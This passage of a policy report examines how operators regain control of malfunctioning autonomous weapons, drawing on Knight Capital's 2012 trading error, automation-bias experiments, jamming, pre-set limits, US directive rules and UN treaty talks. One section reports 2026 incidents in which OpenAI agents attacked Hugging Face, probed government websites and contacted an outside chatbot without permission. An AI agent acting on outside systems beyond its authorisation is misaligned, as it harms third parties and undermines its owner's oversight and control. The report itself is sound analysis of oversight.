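Operators can also take too long to understand a failure that unfolds much faster than a reactor loses water. In 2009, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 recognised within 11 seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings, but then misread what the aircraft was doing. It crashed a few minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. On Apollo 13, according to Scharre, astronauts and ground controllers took 17 minutes to trace their strange readings to an exploded oxygen tank, although the crew had heard the bang.

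### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. In late July 2012 its technicians installed new software on the servers that sent orders to the exchanges, but missed one of the eight. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

When trading began on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server switched the old function back on. The function should have stopped trading once it had filled a customer's order. But an untested change in 2005 had separated it from the part of the program that counted completed trades, so it kept sending orders. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the American market regulator, reports that 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 19,000 trades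 per order. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions and lost over $460 million on them, or around $10 million for each minute of the error.

Knight had a chance to prevent this. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, one of its systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails about an error in the old function. Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After the opening, senior staff saw huge positions building up in one account but could not quickly tell where they came from, because the account combined positions from several sources. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy.

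The engineers tried to find the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers also still had the old function, so orders reaching any of the eight could now trigger the error. In the damage formula, this corresponds to raising the number of weapons sharing the fault from one to eight. The order does not give the time of this repair, so it can't be used to calculate how much of the loss the repair caused.

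An automatic cut-off could have acted much sooner. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. A cut-off that sensitive might have interrupted normal trading, because other positions passed through the same account. But even one set at $100 million would have acted within a minute.

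Knight owned the servers and could have disconnected them at any time, losing some business. Switching off an air defence battery may lead to deaths. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that an odd reading means the 50 launchers have a real fault, and that checking takes two minutes. A real fault would kill 600 people in that time, so waiting would kill 60 on average. Switching off at once is the better choice unless it would lead to more than about 67 deaths when nothing is wrong (60 ÷ 0.9). A commander under missile attack might reasonably leave the launchers on, but one who had seen no enemy missiles for a week should switch them off.

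### AI agents that acted outside their limits

In 2026, OpenAI twice dealt with AI agents that had acted on outside computers without permission. The dates of these incidents show how long an owner can take to regain control of software running on its own machines, although the agents were not weapons.

The attack on the AI company Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

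In the other case, OpenAI agents probed US government websites during the summer. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI disclosed this in late September and paused training its latest models within hours. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to a different incident, on 20 September, in which OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent contacted an outside chatbot. In both accounts, the company could halt the work quickly once it decided to, and most of the delay came before that decision.

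A weapons crew would probably notice an error sooner, because explosions are harder to miss than network traffic. An army could still take days to work out that its own weapon was responsible, particularly if the enemy used similar drones in the same area.

### Experiments on automation bias

A supervisor who trusts a machine too much may not notice its errors. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with 80 students doing a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, while the others watched the instruments without help. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students who had it followed the advice about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

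Professional experience does not seem to solve the problem. In a 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a simulator. All 21 who received a false engine-fire warning shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed no fire. Some later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. The group was small, but if fewer than 87% of such pilots would shut down the engine, there would be less than a 5% chance of all 21 doing so.

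Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew more struck a better balance between the two. This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators worse supervisors than no course, though identifying aircraft in a survey is very different from doing it under fire.

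Practice with failures seems to help. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people running a simulated industrial plant, Elin Bahner and colleagues let some of them see the computer aid fail during training. These people later checked its advice more carefully, but still not completely. An army could provide similar practice by putting false targets into exercises without warning.

ARI concludes that, in realistic conditions, a human on the loop usually ends up accepting the machine's decisions without scrutiny. The experiments support this for machines that rarely fail, because operators have few chances to see an error. They provide less evidence about gross failures, such as a launcher firing at every aircraft in view, which even a trusting operator would probably notice after a few shots.

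### Jamming, false stop signals and weapons in flight

Knight's engineers were working on their own company's servers, but an army has to reach its weapons by radio while an enemy tries to prevent it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the first version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons listed jamming, decoys and spoofing (sending false signals) among the possible causes of failure. Jamming can therefore help cause an error and also block the command that would end it.

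Designers have to choose what a weapon does when it loses contact. If it carries on, the enemy can jam the link to prevent its owner from stopping it. If it stops after a minute of silence, the enemy can disable it by jamming the link for a minute. An army fighting a skilled enemy will be tempted to choose weapons that carry on, even though it cannot correct them without contact. It could also choose a compromise, such as a drone that flies home when it loses contact and fires only at missiles coming towards it.

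An enemy might also imitate the stop signal to disarm a whole force at the start of a battle. Cryptography offers good protection against this. The weapon can require a code that changes every time, so a recording of an old signal is useless. If the code had 64 binary digits and an enemy could try a million guesses a second, finding the right code would take almost 300,000 years on average. An enemy might still get the key from a spy or a captured weapon, so each weapon needs its own. Separate keys make it slower to stop a thousand weapons at once, unless the army also automates sending the signals.

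Some weapons, such as the Harpy, may be impossible to recall after launch. With others, such as the Switchblade loitering munition, operators can call off the attack during the final approach if the link works and they recognise the mistake in time.

A failed weapon can cause trouble even if it stops firing. Scharre compares an armed drone that no longer responds to commands with a mad guard dog. Friendly troops would have to stay out of the drone's way.

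### Limits set before release

If people cannot be sure of reaching a weapon after they release it, the most reliable limits are the ones they set beforehand. Each limit reduces one term in the damage formula. The table uses the earlier example of 50 launchers, each with 16 missiles, firing two a minute and killing three people with each wrong attack. It assumes that every launcher has the fault and that the radio link is down in every row except the last.

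| Limit | Term it reduces | Deaths | Military cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2,400 | None |
| Launchers switch off after three minutes | Minutes to correction | 900 | Late targets escape |
| Area contains only five possible wrong targets per launcher | Attacks possible | 750 | Targets outside the area escape |
| Four attacks per launcher, then new permission | Attacks the ammunition allows | 600 | Launchers stop during a large raid |
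| Army switches on ten launchers first | Weapons sharing the fault | 480 | First salvo is weaker |
| Launchers switch off after one minute without contact | Minutes to correction | 300 | Enemy can disarm them by jamming |
| Person approves each target | Attacks per minute | 0 to 2,400 | Needs staff, time and a radio link |

The limit on the number of attacks is the easiest to trust, because a launcher loaded with four missiles cannot fire more than four. A limit on area works only if the weapon can determine its location, which jamming can prevent. An area limit also keeps the weapon in the kind of place its designers tested it for, a benefit the formula does not include. ARI gives the example of image-recognition software trained on pictures of Houston, which would do badly in Russia or Germany because the landscape looks different.

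The American military has accepted such limits before. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defence, describes a deep-water mine called CAPTOR that ignored ships on the surface and listened only for submarines. It was very unlikely to harm civilians by mistake, since there were none in its part of the sea. The paper also describes LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could search about 160 square kilometres for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never put it into service because they thought the risk of wrong attacks was too high, especially in longer or wider searches. A data link would have let operators supervise it, but would have raised the price and given the enemy something to attack.

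Limits on area hinder an attack most when the target moves. After an hour, a missile launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 40 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. One LOCAAS could have searched only about 3% of that. A commander would have to send many weapons, widen the area or find the launcher sooner.

International law already limits how long some mines can remain active. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows no more than one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days. The United States, Russia and Israel accepted these rules, so states that oppose a ban on a weapon may still agree to numerical limits on how long it stays dangerous. A loitering munition would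 need a limit of minutes or hours instead of months.

Approval of each target has the widest range in the table because it depends on how carefully the operator checks. People also make many of the errors themselves. According to CNAS, an analysis of the war in Afghanistan found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces were responsible for, and that human operators made most of those mistakes.

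Work considers a general requirement for human supervision unrealistic. His example is the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small warheads over a group of vehicles. Each warhead picks a vehicle and attacks it within seconds, so supervising them would take 40 operators, and commanders might use less precise weapons instead. The argument is good when applied to that bomb, whose warheads attack one small area that a person has just chosen. It is much weaker for a drone that searches for hours, because an operator would have time to look at each target and the situation could have changed since launch.

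Commanders could also put more effort into the decisions they make beforehand. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive", based on the instructions patients leave for doctors in case they become unable to decide for themselves. Commanders and specialists would watch the weapon in simulations, slowed down if it acts too fast for people to follow, and then agree on what it may do. This would give them time to think, which a supervisor in combat rarely has. The directive would not help with a situation that nobody had simulated, and Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for one to satisfy ethical and legal concerns.

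### American rules and suppliers' limits

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, sets guidelines meant to reduce the chance and consequences of failures. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS points out that this does not require a person to be in or on the loop. An official quoted by Breaking Defense (2023) said that the directive sets requirements and does not prohibit any particular weapon.

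Several of those requirements concern regaining control. If a weapon cannot finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions from an operator. Operators must have clear procedures for switching it on and off. The military must test it under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need. The directive sets no fixed limits on the duration, area or number of attacks, so its effect depends on what each commander intends and how strict the reviewers are.

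These rules date from January 2023, the latest revision listed by the Congressional Research Service (2026). According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending. The Pentagon has meanwhile been expanding its use of such weapons. On 30 September it announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

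Internal reviews can miss serious faults. Knight Capital was also subject to a rule that required it to control the risks of automated trading. Its staff had concluded that it complied, and its chief executive signed a certificate five months before the error, but their reviews did not cover what would happen if the order-sending system malfunctioned. The SEC fined the company $12 million in its first case under that rule, but only after the loss (SEC, 2013). ARI wants Congress to require more before the Pentagon signs a contract, including a standard document listing the known ways a system can fail.

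AI companies set some limits of their own. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected these restrictions, and Anthropic sued the Trump administration over the dispute in March 2026. OpenAI said in February 2026 that, under its agreement with the Pentagon, its models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. That limit may exclude very little, because the directive does not always require a person in or on the loop.

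A supplier's limits also apply only to its own products. The Harpy and the Phalanx gun work without a language model, and an army that dislikes one company's terms can buy from another or use a freely available model. These limits are therefore more likely to delay a particular use than prevent it.

### The treaty talks

In October 2026, 163 states voted in the United Nations General Assembly for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). The vote did not start any negotiations, because the talks take place under the CCW, whose members decide by consensus. One government can therefore block a proposal that nearly all others support.

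CCW members met in Geneva for five days in November. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend its legal form, which could include a binding protocol. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. A News reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026.

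The ICRC wants that treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict all others. A ban on unpredictable weapons would need a test that different armies could apply in the same way, and states have not agreed on one. Limits on time, area and number of attacks would be easier to write down but hard to verify. Inspectors could count the missiles a launcher holds, but they cannot see a drone's software settings from outside, and its owner could change those settings the next day.
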